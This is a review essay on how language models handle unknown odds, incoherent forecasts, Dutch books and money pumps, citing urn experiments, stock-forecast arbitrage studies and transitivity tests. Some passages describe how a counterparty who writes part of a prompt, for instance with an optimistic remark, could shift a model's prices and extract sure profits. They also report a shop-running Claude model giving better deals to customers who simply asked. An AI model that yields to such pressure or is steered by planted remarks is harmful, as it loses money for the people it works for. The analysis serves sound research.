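In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between two urns of 50 balls. One held 25 red and 25 black, and the prompt didn't specify the other's mix. Drawing a red ball from either urn won the same prize, such as $30. The researchers varied the prize, the wording and the order of the urns, and counted how often each model chose the urn with the known mix. They mostly tested small models whose weights anyone can download, including Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion parameters), Llama 3.1, and Olmo3 (7 billion).

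Most of the models took the known urn nearly every time, a much stronger aversion to unknown probabilities than people typically have. This is odd because elsewhere Qwen3-4B chose much like someone maximising expected winnings when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. It switched from a sure sum to a gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more on average, and it gave losses about the same weight as gains.

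Tak and colleagues found that one version of Olmo3, trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, chose largely by the order in which the urns appeared. This made it seem neutral between them. A rate near 50 percent can therefore occur when a model isn't comparing the urns at all.

A rate near 100 percent doesn't imply a strong preference either. The models always produced their most likely next word, so a model with only a slight preference for the known urn could pick it every time.

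The bigger problem is that red was the only winning colour. A model that guesses that 49 percent of the unknown balls are red has reason to choose the known urn every time, even if it isn't averse to ambiguity. It would choose the unknown urn if black won instead. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found such colour leanings in a gambling task with coloured boxes, where a Gemini model leaned toward red and a DeepSeek model leaned about as strongly away from it. The money pump works only if the model prefers the known urn for both colours at the same stakes, which a test with one colour can't establish.

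### Making a model sad

Experiments with people have found that sadness reduces ambiguity aversion. Tak and colleagues tried to induce sadness in models, either by telling the model in the prompt to pretend to be sad or by adding a vector derived from sad text to its internal activations. The prompt made Qwen3-4B slightly more averse to the unknown urn, the opposite of the human effect. The vector made Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3 less averse, and in Qwen3-4B the change was largest at high stakes. Qwen3-8B behaved erratically.

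The vector's effect looks more human, but it could also come from confusion. A model that starts near 100 percent has little room to move except down, and a model confused by the vector will choose more nearly at random, which looks like neutrality. In one published transcript, Qwen3-8B with a strong fear vector repeatedly loses track of the question.

Although the prompt's effect was small, it matters more for exploitation because a counterparty can often write part of what a model reads but can rarely alter its activations directly.

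### Betting on both colours

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 16 classic psychology questions. In the urn question, the model chooses between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and an urn with 100 balls in an unknown mix, and wins $20 if it draws red. It then makes the same choice with $20 for drawing black. The model answers both parts in one response, giving its choices, its confidence and a brief explanation. The researchers asked each model every question 100 times.

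GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B chose the known urn for both colours in all 100 runs. This design passes the both-colours test because, if the models strictly preferred the known urn for both colours, no single probability of red could explain their choices.

However, the models may not have had a strict preference, since the question has no option for indifference. An expected-utility maximiser that gives red a probability of exactly 0.5 has no reason to favour either urn, and could choose the known one both times just to break the tie, although Bini and colleagues class that pair of choices as irrational.

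A model that sees the two urns as equally good might also choose by position, and the published prompt lists the known urn first both times. The four models don't always take the first option, since all of them chose a sure $500, listed second, over an even chance of $1,000 in the same battery. But that doesn't show how they choose when two options seem equally good.

The perfect score may also exaggerate the models' preference. Bini and colleagues set the *temperature*, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0.5. This squares the odds between two answers, so three to one becomes nine to one. They also restricted sampling to the most likely words that together make up 90 percent of the probability, which can remove the less likely answer. Original odds just above three to one could therefore produce the same answer in all 100 runs.

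Suspicion is another possible explanation. A single urn can't be short of both colours, but the instructions tell the model to treat the two scenarios as completely separate. The model could therefore be choosing as if each scenario had a new urn, with too few balls of whichever colour wins.

### Sensitivity to expected utility

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, used urns to measure how reliably a model picks the option with the highest expected utility, given its own beliefs and values. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose from menus of two to four gambles, drawn from a pool of 30 with three levels of ambiguity and prizes of up to $3. Each model first wrote a short assessment of every gamble, then chose based on these assessments. Helzner collected about 300 choices per model at each of five temperatures, and varied the positions of the options because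 early runs had shown a position bias.

The analysis assumes that the model chooses gamble r with probability

P(r) = exp(α η_r) / Σ exp(α η_s),

where η_r is the expected utility of gamble r, the sum runs over every gamble s on the menu, and α is the model's sensitivity. At α = 0 the choice is random, and at very high values the model almost always takes the best option. GPT-4o's estimated α fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. For two gambles whose expected utilities differ by 0.05, this means choosing the better one 99.6 percent of the time at the lower temperature and 93 percent at the higher. Claude's estimates varied between 53 and 85 with no clear trend.

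A high α is compatible with ambiguity aversion. Helzner infers the model's beliefs about each gamble from its choices, and the method can fit almost any pattern of beliefs across the 30 gambles. If a model avoids the ambiguous gambles, the fitted beliefs can give them a low chance of winning, and α stays high. The method doesn't force the inferred chances of red and black from the same urn to add up to one. Helzner says that testing for ambiguity aversion is outside the study's scope.

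| Study | Models | Known urn chosen for both colours? | Order varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues | Mostly small open models | Tested red only | Yes |
| Bini and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B | Yes, in every run | No |
| Helzner | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not tested | Yes |

### Putting a price on known odds

A small price would distinguish a real preference from a way of breaking ties. Suppose the known urn pays $18 and the unknown urn pays $20. A model that was only breaking a tie should now take the unknown urn for at least one colour. If it still prefers the known urn for both, no single probability p of red can explain its choices. Setting the utility of winning nothing at zero, they would require

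0.5 u(18) > p u(20) and 0.5 u(18) > (1 − p) u(20).

Adding the two gives u(18) > u(20), which would mean that the model prefers less money.

Dembo and colleagues analysed a test of this kind on people, using three assets, only one of which paid out in a state of known probability, one third. Suppose the known asset costs more than the first uncertain asset and less than the second, and a subject buys more of the known asset than of the first. An expected-utility maximiser would do this only if they thought the first uncertain state had a probability below one third. Now swap the prices of the uncertain assets. If the subject again buys more of the known asset than of the cheaper uncertain one, the second uncertain state must also have a probability below one third. But the two probabilities must add up to two thirds, so an expected-utility maximiser wouldn't make both choices. Indifference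 can't explain them either, because the known asset costs more than the cheaper uncertain one each time.

Facing unknown probabilities didn't make people less consistent. Dembo and colleagues scored each subject by how far they had to shrink the subject's budgets before the inconsistencies disappeared. A score of 0.9 means inconsistent choices wasted up to 10 percent of the budget. Only 13 percent of subjects were perfectly consistent with maximising any utility function, but the distribution of scores was very similar in an otherwise identical experiment with known probabilities. When choices were tested against expected utility with equal probabilities, 28.6 percent of subjects scored above 0.9, compared with 68.2 percent under a broader class of models that allows several priors. The same method would give a language model a graded score instead of a label based on two answers.

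Researchers can also introduce a price by asking players how much they would stake. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,486 such decisions from 246 adult participant records. In some tasks, participants also chose the winning colour. Staff filled the unknown part of each urn at random without knowing anyone's choices, which removes the reason to suspect a stacked urn. The stakes are only a rough measure of value, because staking more also improved a participant's chance of being selected to play.

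Testers should also ask for selling prices, because a model can prefer the known urn for both colours without disliking ambiguity. A model that assigns 40 percent to red and 40 percent to black would do so because its probabilities are incoherent. It would sell a $100 ticket on each colour for about $40 and lose about $20 whichever ball was drawn. A maxmin agent would avoid this loss because it asks more for a ticket than it would pay for one.

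Models may set selling prices badly for reasons unrelated to ambiguity aversion. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for the most it would pay for everyday items such as a mug and the least it would accept for them. Its average buying price was $7.89 and its average selling price was $5.17, the reverse of the usual human pattern. A counterparty who could trade at those averages would make $2.72 each time it sold the model an item and bought it back. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to quote fair prices instead of looking after their own interests. A test with urn tickets would therefore need to include tickets on the known urn to separate this problem from ambiguity aversion.

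### Copying people

Models trained on human text may choose the known urn because people do. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy human choices. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other and a safe sum in one of them. The models took the safe sum more often when it was in the currency that people preferred. This effect weakened as the safe sum fell from 10 units to 5, so the models copied people less when copying meant giving up more units.

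In a second study, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the two currencies equally would rather have 12 than 11, so this preference is no evidence that people favor Tenits. The models still favored the currency people had chosen.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion in the research, the more loss-averse the models' choices became, even when the text called it a bias. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may have been following instructions. But Bini and colleagues found something similar when they gave models a summary of the biases in prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose under risk, and told them to avoid those mistakes. On three questions about these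 biases, the share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points. They attribute the drop to information overload, but the models copying the biases in the summary would also explain it.

In these experiments, the human behaviour was in the prompt. The results make it plausible that models also copy behaviour from their training data, but don't show that any particular choice came from that data.

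A model that copied the spread of human choices would not produce the near-perfect rates in the urn experiments. Ambiguity aversion was the better explanation for fewer than half of Dembo's subjects, so such a model would often fail to show Ellsberg's pattern. A model that had learned the textbook summary, "people prefer the known urn", could choose that urn every time.

### Recalling the puzzle

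The urn prompts closely resemble Ellsberg's, so a model may be repeating the well-known answer to his puzzle. The experiments kept the urns and their uncertain mixes, so they can't distinguish recall of that answer from a general tendency in how the model responds to unknown odds.

However, models don't always show a human bias just because it is famous. Loss aversion is also famous, but when Bini and colleagues asked the models whether they would accept an even bet to win $110 or lose $100, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer in all 100 runs. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer in 66 and 88 percent of runs, respectively.

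For GPT-4 and Llama, the difference may lie in the cost. Turning down the bet gives up $5 on average, whereas choosing the known urn costs nothing if the unknown urn is as likely to contain either colour. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found a similar contrast in nine models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano. When a gamble and a sure sum had the same expected value, eight of the nine chose the gamble at most 38 percent of the time. But their loss aversion was weak. They gave losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times the weight of gains, compared with about 2 in the usual human estimates. (Those estimates are themselves in dispute: the analyses that Yechiam and Tarabeih used range from 1.07 to 1.96.)

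This, together with Qwen3-4B's near-maximising behaviour, suggests that some models may be cautious mainly when caution doesn't lower their expected payoff. Such a model would choose Ellsberg's pattern at equal stakes, but not when doing so meant accepting a lower expected payoff. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro don't fit this explanation, since they often turned down a favourable bet.

### A stable attitude

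A model with a stable attitude to ambiguity should behave similarly in unfamiliar settings and with different wording. Language models can be stable in this way about risk. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared six models with 100 people on navigation, medical triage and financial allocation. Most of the models were consistent within each task, and their order from cautious to bold stayed much the same across tasks. They also varied less than the people.

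But training on similar human text doesn't seem to give every model the same attitude. In the gambling task with coloured boxes, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* found that Gemini was more risk-averse, while Claude and DeepSeek were strongly risk-seeking. Later training may explain part of this difference. Bini and colleagues conjecture that learning from human ratings makes models' preferences more human-like, but the models they compared also differed in size and training data.

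Instructions had a modest effect on how the 12 models answered the battery's preference questions. Telling them to think as rational investors who maximise expected utility raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points, and telling them to think as ordinary retail investors lowered it by about the same amount. These averages cover all six preference questions, including the urns.

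### Larger and newer models

None of the three urn studies tested a leading model of 2026. Bini and colleagues found that the large, recent models in their sample were about 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give human-like answers to preference questions. If that trend continued, today's leading models would choose the known urn at least as often as the models in the urn studies. But the sample used by Bini and colleagues ends with models from 2024, and the weak loss aversion in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano suggests that newer models don't show every human bias.

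Better reasoning may not change the urn choices either. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning before answering moved models toward maximising expected value, yet Qwen3-4B still preferred the known urn. When the two urns have equal expected value, even a perfect maximiser could choose the known one every time, and its reasoning would affect that choice only if the known urn paid less.

A larger model is also more likely to recognise Ellsberg's puzzle, so a good test would disguise it. A tester could describe one supplier that delivers on time exactly half the time and a new one with no record. The model would then choose between a bet on the first supplier that pays $18 and a bet on the second that pays $20. It would make this choice in two separate sessions, with the suppliers listed in random order. On-time delivery would win in one session and late delivery in the other. A model that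 expects new suppliers to be punctual would choose the new supplier for the on-time bet. Only a model that chose the known supplier both times would give up money in the way the money pump requires.

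## Sure-loss bets against language models' forecasts

Language models often state probabilities that are inconsistent with one another, or incoherent, and a bettor could in principle profit from this without knowing anything about what will happen. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest such profit against 15 models that forecast stock returns. It averaged about 21 cents per $100 staked against the most coherent model and nearly $20 against the least coherent. Because the losses come from incoherence, a model can be exploited this way even if it has no aversion to unknown odds. The losses shrink greatly when a model answers related questions together.

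### The most profitable set of bets

Suppose a model states probabilities for several events. The first step is to split the possible outcomes into *atoms*, one for each possible combination of the events happening or not happening. For example, "the price rises" and "the price moves by more than 1 percent" give four atoms: a large rise, a small rise, a large fall, and a small fall or no change.

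The bettor treats each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and can buy or sell at that price. Let p_i be the stated probability of event i, and let b_i be the stake on it, meaning the number of $1 tickets the bettor buys (negative for tickets sold). Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 if it doesn't. In atom j, the bettor gains

Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i).

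The *arbitrage profit* is the largest gain the bettor can guarantee in every atom:

L(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i) ], with Σ |b_i| ≤ 1.

Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. Because the gains and the limit are linear, the best bets solve a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The calculation uses only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the events, so nobody has to wait for the outcomes. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, had proposed applying this calculation to language models. Measuring incoherence by a guaranteed loss of limited size is an older idea, which *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces to Schervish and colleagues.

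In one very incoherent case, a model gave these probabilities for a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations:

- between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The first two ranges make up the third, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the two smaller ranges, for $0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the whole range for $0.2722. If the return lands between −1 and 1, the bettor receives a third of a dollar on one of the smaller ranges and pays out the same amount on the whole range. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

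### The nearest coherent forecast

The arbitrage profit is also the distance between the model's forecast and the nearest coherent one. To see why, suppose an opponent picks the outcome (an atom) after seeing the bets. The worst atom for the bettor is as damaging as the worst probability distribution over atoms, because an average of gains is never below the lowest of them. The bettor's guaranteed profit is therefore the lowest expected gain over all distributions.

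The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, implies that the profit stays the same if the opponent has to choose the distribution first. The bettor then knows the probability π(E_i) of every event and gains the most by staking everything on the event whose stated probability is furthest from it. The opponent, expecting this, chooses the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible. So

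L(p) = min over π of [ max over i of |π(E_i) − p_i| ].

In the example, raising the probabilities of the two smaller ranges by about 0.011 and lowering that of the whole range by the same amount makes the forecast coherent, and no smaller change would.

An incoherent forecast must also be inaccurate, because the true probabilities are coherent, whatever they are. If a forecast has an arbitrage profit of 0.2, it must be wrong by at least 0.2 about at least one event.

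### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. Each prompt listed the stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the company. The model gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range or combination of ranges. The four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, form 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain one. Each question went to a fresh session, as if different users had asked. Including later variations, the study made 365,100 queries.

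The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights anyone can download, for most of their tests, because early trials suggested that it was unusually coherent. The average arbitrage profit against it was 0.0021 per unit staked. Rounding can't explain this, since the model gave four decimal places and rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days but reached 0.01 on only 6, so a betting fee of 1 percent of the stake would have protected the model on the other 94.

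All 14 other models were less coherent, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, and bets against it made an average profit of 0.199. At least one of its 14 probabilities was therefore wrong by about 20 percentage points on average. The researchers used each provider's default reasoning setting, so differences in how much the models reasoned may explain part of the ranking.

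The models differed much less in accuracy. Their *Brier scores*, which average the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in arbitrage profit and 32 in Brier score. But the rankings by profit and by Brier score largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

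Some agreement is inevitable, because incoherence implies error. An error of 0.199 on one event out of 14 adds at least 0.199²/14, or about 0.003, to the expected Brier score. This is a small part of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst scores. The true contribution could be larger, since the calculation counts an error on only one event. Models that are better in general may also do better at both tasks.

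### Events that depend on each other

Models' forecasts are harder to keep coherent when they cover combinations of events. When the researchers added 16 events about pairs of stocks, such as "stock A lands in its lowest range and stock B in its highest", the average profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than the entire average profit in the main test. Adding events that linked several days also raised the profit.

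But adding events cannot lower the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore the new tickets. Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight events, where each set contained the four ranges for stock A and four joint events about both stocks. In the linked sets, the four joint events made up one of stock A's ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the other sets, each joint event belonged to a different range, so this constraint did not apply. The average profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets. In a similar comparison across two days, the difference was 0.002.

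A counterparty who can choose the questions should therefore ask about events that add up to one another, and about many of them.

### Remarks that shouldn't matter

The researchers also changed the prompt in various ways while keeping the same 14 events and GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| List how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count those frequencies itself and start from them | Much higher |
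| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Add an irrelevant remark from the user | Higher for most remarks, by up to about ten times |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask together about two events with a looser logical relation | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average five answers to each question | Slightly lower |

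The top two rows may differ because a model that has to count 60 returns in every session can miscount differently each time, while a model that receives the frequencies always starts from the same numbers.

The irrelevant remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". The largest effects came from a remark in which the user was optimistic about the stock and one in which the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent.

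Adding the same gut-feeling remark to every question could make the model's forecasts inconsistent. Suppose the model would otherwise give an event 0.30 and its complement 0.70, and the remark moves each answer a tenth of the way toward 0.70. The answers become 0.34 and 0.70, which add up to 1.04. The arbitrage profit is then 0.02, about ten times the average in the main test.

A counterparty who writes part of the prompt could do better by using different remarks for different trades. If a model prices a ticket at $0.50 normally and at $0.55 after an optimistic remark, the counterparty can buy the ticket in a session without the remark and sell it back in a session with it, for a certain profit of 5 cents. The experiment didn't test this, because each version used the same remark for all 14 questions.

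### One session or many

When GPT-OSS-120B gave all 14 probabilities in one answer, the remaining arbitrage profit was about what rounding alone would produce. The model can evidently make these probabilities consistent when it gives them together. Averaging can never raise the mean profit, but it helped much less because it can't correct an error that the model makes every time, and 95 percent of the answers were the same in all five attempts.

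Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect of separate sessions with questions about world events. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B three kinds of test, with ten scenarios of each kind:

- *Normalization*: an event and its complement must have probabilities that add up to 1.
- *Monotonicity*: raising the threshold that an event must pass can't make the event more likely.
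- *Extensionality*: two descriptions of the same event must receive the same probability.

When each question was asked in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and test produced violations in more than half the scenarios. Gemini gave a 60 percent chance that Russia would control at least 70 percent of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80 percent chance that it would control at least 75 percent. A bettor could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the 70 percent condition holds for $0.60, and sell the same kind of ticket on the 75 percent condition for $0.80. The second ticket pays only if the first does, so the bettor gains at least $0.20.

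When the questions came one after another in a single chat, the violation rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. The models could see their earlier answers and make later ones fit. This can preserve a mistake if the first answer was bad.

The high violation rates in separate chats don't show how much money is at stake. Filbry and colleagues counted even the smallest difference as a violation, and the models' answers were partly random. Each monotonicity scenario had six thresholds, and one slip among them was enough for a violation. Some pairs of questions also differed in meaning, so a coherent forecaster could give them different probabilities. For example, a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, and a share price can dip below $100 during the day without closing below it.

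In some systems, no single model sees all the questions. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes an agent that split a question about the largest American AI startup IPO of 2026 among four specialist models, one for each type of company. Exactly one type could win, yet the four probabilities added up to 2.50. A bettor who sold the agent a ticket on each type, paying $1 if that type won, would collect $2.50 and pay out $1. Kotawala proves that coherent components guarantee a coherent system only when no logical relation links the questions that different components answer. The problem persisted when the models could retrieve information, when the prompts reflected the full set of alternatives, and when another model combined the answers.

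### Checks on ordinary forecasting questions

In an earlier study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) looked for smaller inconsistencies across many topics. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, had GPT-4o write logically related ones, and then applied ten checks. Some resemble the tests above, some compare "and" and "or" questions with their parts, and others involve conditional probabilities. For example, the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of "A and B".

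They too measured incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee, but their bettor trades with a *logarithmic market maker*, which pays traders according to how far they move its prices toward the truth. If a model gives an event probability p and its complement probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

The logarithmic measure is about 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, which is the threshold Paleka and colleagues set for failing a check. For forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, it is about 0.057. The linear program gives 0.05 for both pairs, because each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1. The logarithmic measure gives more weight to inconsistencies near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability can mean a large change in the odds.

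Because the linear program covers all the events at once, it can find sure-loss bets that checks on pairs miss. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to each of three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, but all three add up to 1.2. The linear program finds a guaranteed profit of 0.067 from selling the model a third of a ticket on each outcome.

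Reasoning models also failed often. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58 percent of complement checks and 56 percent of paraphrase checks. Less coherent models tended to be less accurate, but the strength of the relation depended on the check. For the conditional-probability rule described above, the correlation between incoherence and the Brier score was 0.92 on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For complements, it was 0.60 and −0.36, respectively. Anyone using coherence as a proxy for accuracy on questions about the distant future would therefore have to choose the checks carefully.

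Improving accuracy doesn't improve every kind of coherence either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of events. After training, its guaranteed losses on the ten checks were 15 percent lower overall but 46 percent higher for complements.

### Correcting the forecasts

The bettor's calculation also yields a corrected forecast. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that takes a question, generates related ones, and gets GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for all of them. It then replaces its original answer with the coherent one that the bettor would use. The researchers could apply this correction up to four times in a row.

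| Rule used for correction | Times applied | Average guaranteed profit over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Complements | 1 | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Complements | 4 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrases | 1 | 0.028 | 0.176 |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 1 | 0.021 | 0.172 |
| Expected evidence | 4 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The *expected evidence* rule requires the probability of an event to equal the average of its probabilities given that some other event does or doesn't happen. Correcting forecasts with this rule or with paraphrases slightly improved accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. Correcting with complements made the model more coherent about complements but less coherent overall and less accurate. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy across the methods.

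The correction improves the combined logarithmic score of the related questions whatever the outcome, but it can worsen the forecast for the one question the user asked. Suppose an urn holds only red and black balls, and a forecaster gives each color a 0.6 chance of being drawn when red's true chance is 0.8. The correction changes both forecasts to 0.5. The error for black falls from 0.4 to 0.3, but the error for red rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If a model answers questions containing "not" less accurately than the originals, averaging its original forecast with the one implied by the negated question can make a good answer worse.

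Kotawala corrects whole groups of forecasts by moving them to the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance. In the urn example, the total squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.18. The expected total Brier score improves by at least the squared distance moved, provided the true probabilities obey the assumed logic. That condition can fail with real questions, for instance when someone resolves an "A or B" question inconsistently with the separate questions about A and B.

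Correcting incoherent forecasts is most valuable to users who wouldn't otherwise notice the incoherence. On 1,770 resolved bets, incoherence lowered bettors' performance, measured on a logarithmic scale, by 0.115 nats per bet. The loss was only 0.006 nats for bettors who first made the forecasts coherent themselves.

### What a guaranteed profit leaves out

Nobody could collect the profits that Andrews and Sarkar calculated, because the models only output probabilities and did not have to bet on them. A model trading with real money might refuse unfamiliar bets, charge a margin or detect that one customer kept placing related bets. It might also be easier to exploit than its forecasts suggest if it trades carelessly. The calculated profits measure how much a bettor could make if the model accepted every bet at its stated probabilities.

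A model that allows only a small arbitrage profit can still lose money if its beliefs are wrong. A model certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150 percent would be coherent, and one that answers 50 percent to every question passes the checks on complements, paraphrases and expected evidence. For most forecasters that allow only small arbitrage profits, an opponent who knows more about the events is probably a greater danger than an arbitrageur.

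The measure depends on which events the tester includes, so results from different studies may not be comparable. A tester who finds no profit with 14 events could still find one after adding a fifteenth. The stock study covers a narrow kind of question, and its tests of prompting used only GPT-OSS-120B. When the researchers asked that model about single days two, five and ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the next-day figure.

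### Incoherence and aversion to unknown odds

The linear program assumes that a model would both buy and sell at the probability it states, but an ambiguity-averse agent wouldn't. If the maxmin agent reported its buying price of 0.30 for each colour from urn B, the program would find an arbitrage profit of 0.20 that no bettor could collect.

Even the stock example's values, 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, could be the lowest probabilities in a set of priors that agree on the probability of the whole range but disagree about how it is split between the two parts. So when the parts sum to less than the whole, a single gap isn't enough to identify the cause. Gaps in the other direction are easier to interpret. Gemini gave 50 percent to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and 55 percent to a candidate who isn't a Democrat. These can't be the buying prices of an ambiguity-averse agent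 that avoids sure losses, because it would pay $1.05 for two tickets that together return $1.

Other evidence points to incoherence as the main problem. The models were asked for probabilities, not for the most they would pay. The size of the gaps depended on remarks about coffee and phone batteries, which have no bearing on the odds. The gaps almost disappeared when the model saw all the events together, although this gave it no new information about the stock.

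An incoherent forecaster can lose on a bundle of bets placed at once, while the ambiguity-averse agent in Elga and Gustafsson's money pump loses only when news arrives between offers. The forecaster can fix its incoherence by comparing its answers before it trades, but the ambiguity-averse agent has to remember its original plan to avoid the loss. One model could have both weaknesses, and making its probabilities coherent wouldn't show how it chooses when it considers several probabilities possible.

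### If models could state ranges

A model that stated a range of probabilities for each event could buy bets at the lower end and sell them at the upper end, as the maxmin agent does. No bettor could then guarantee a profit against it, as long as at least one probability distribution gives every event a probability within its stated range.

The distance result gives the width that such ranges would need. If every range extends by the same margin above and below its stated probability, the smallest margin that works is the arbitrage profit. In the stock example, this margin is about 1.1 percentage points. Averaged over the stock-days, it would be about 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

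Testers would have to reward narrow ranges as well as safe ones, since a model that always answered "between 0 and 100 percent" would never lose but would be useless. They would also have to check that the ranges stay consistent between sessions. If a model says 50 to 54 percent in one session and 56 to 60 percent after an optimistic remark in another, a bettor can buy a $1 ticket from it for $0.54 and sell it back for $0.56.

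Wide ranges could also create the other weakness, because a model that chose by the lower ends of its ranges would be ambiguity-averse, and news between offers could then make it pay to keep what it already had. So it matters why a range is wide. A margin that only covers inconsistent answers should shrink when the model considers all the events together, while one that reflects missing evidence should shrink only when the model gets more data.

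## Language model agents in trades, shops and markets

An incoherent forecast can lose a model money only if somebody trades on it. Some language models now quote prices and sell goods to real customers, so we can see what they lose and who gains. Simple money pumps work only on agents with circular preferences, and researchers have found few such preferences in language models' choices between gambles. In a shop that Anthropic let its model Claude run, many of the losses came from giving better deals to customers who simply asked for them. None of the reported losses required an aversion to unknown odds, and some were the opposite of what such an aversion would produce.

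### Circular preferences in the laboratory

In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showed, according to Andrews, that a counterparty can exploit language models directly by building Dutch books against their incoherent probabilities and money pumps against their circular preferences. The paper's repair corrects a model's answers after the model has given them.

If a model prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, a program that checks all three answers before any trade can detect the cycle and overrule one of the answers. Someone still has to decide which one, because the cycle doesn't show which answer is wrong.

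*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested how common circular preferences are in ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models chose between pairs of gambles drawn from sets of five. One set ran in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. A set like this can reveal circular preferences in a chooser who picks the larger prize when two chances are close and the better chance when they are far apart. Such a chooser prefers each gamble to the next but prefers the last to the first.

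The researchers presented every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. The model made each choice in a new session and could answer with only a single token, so it could not write out any reasoning.

Because the models' answers are partly random, one circle among them proves little. Song and colleagues therefore used two statistical standards. Under the first, a model that chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must also choose A over C at least half the time. The second allows the model to draw a complete ranking at random for each choice. This requires, for any three gambles, that

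P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Of 600 tests, 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, and only one concerned the first standard. All 11 came from versions that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Wording also had an effect, as six of the violations occurred when the prompt gave chances as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize, although the gambles were the same.

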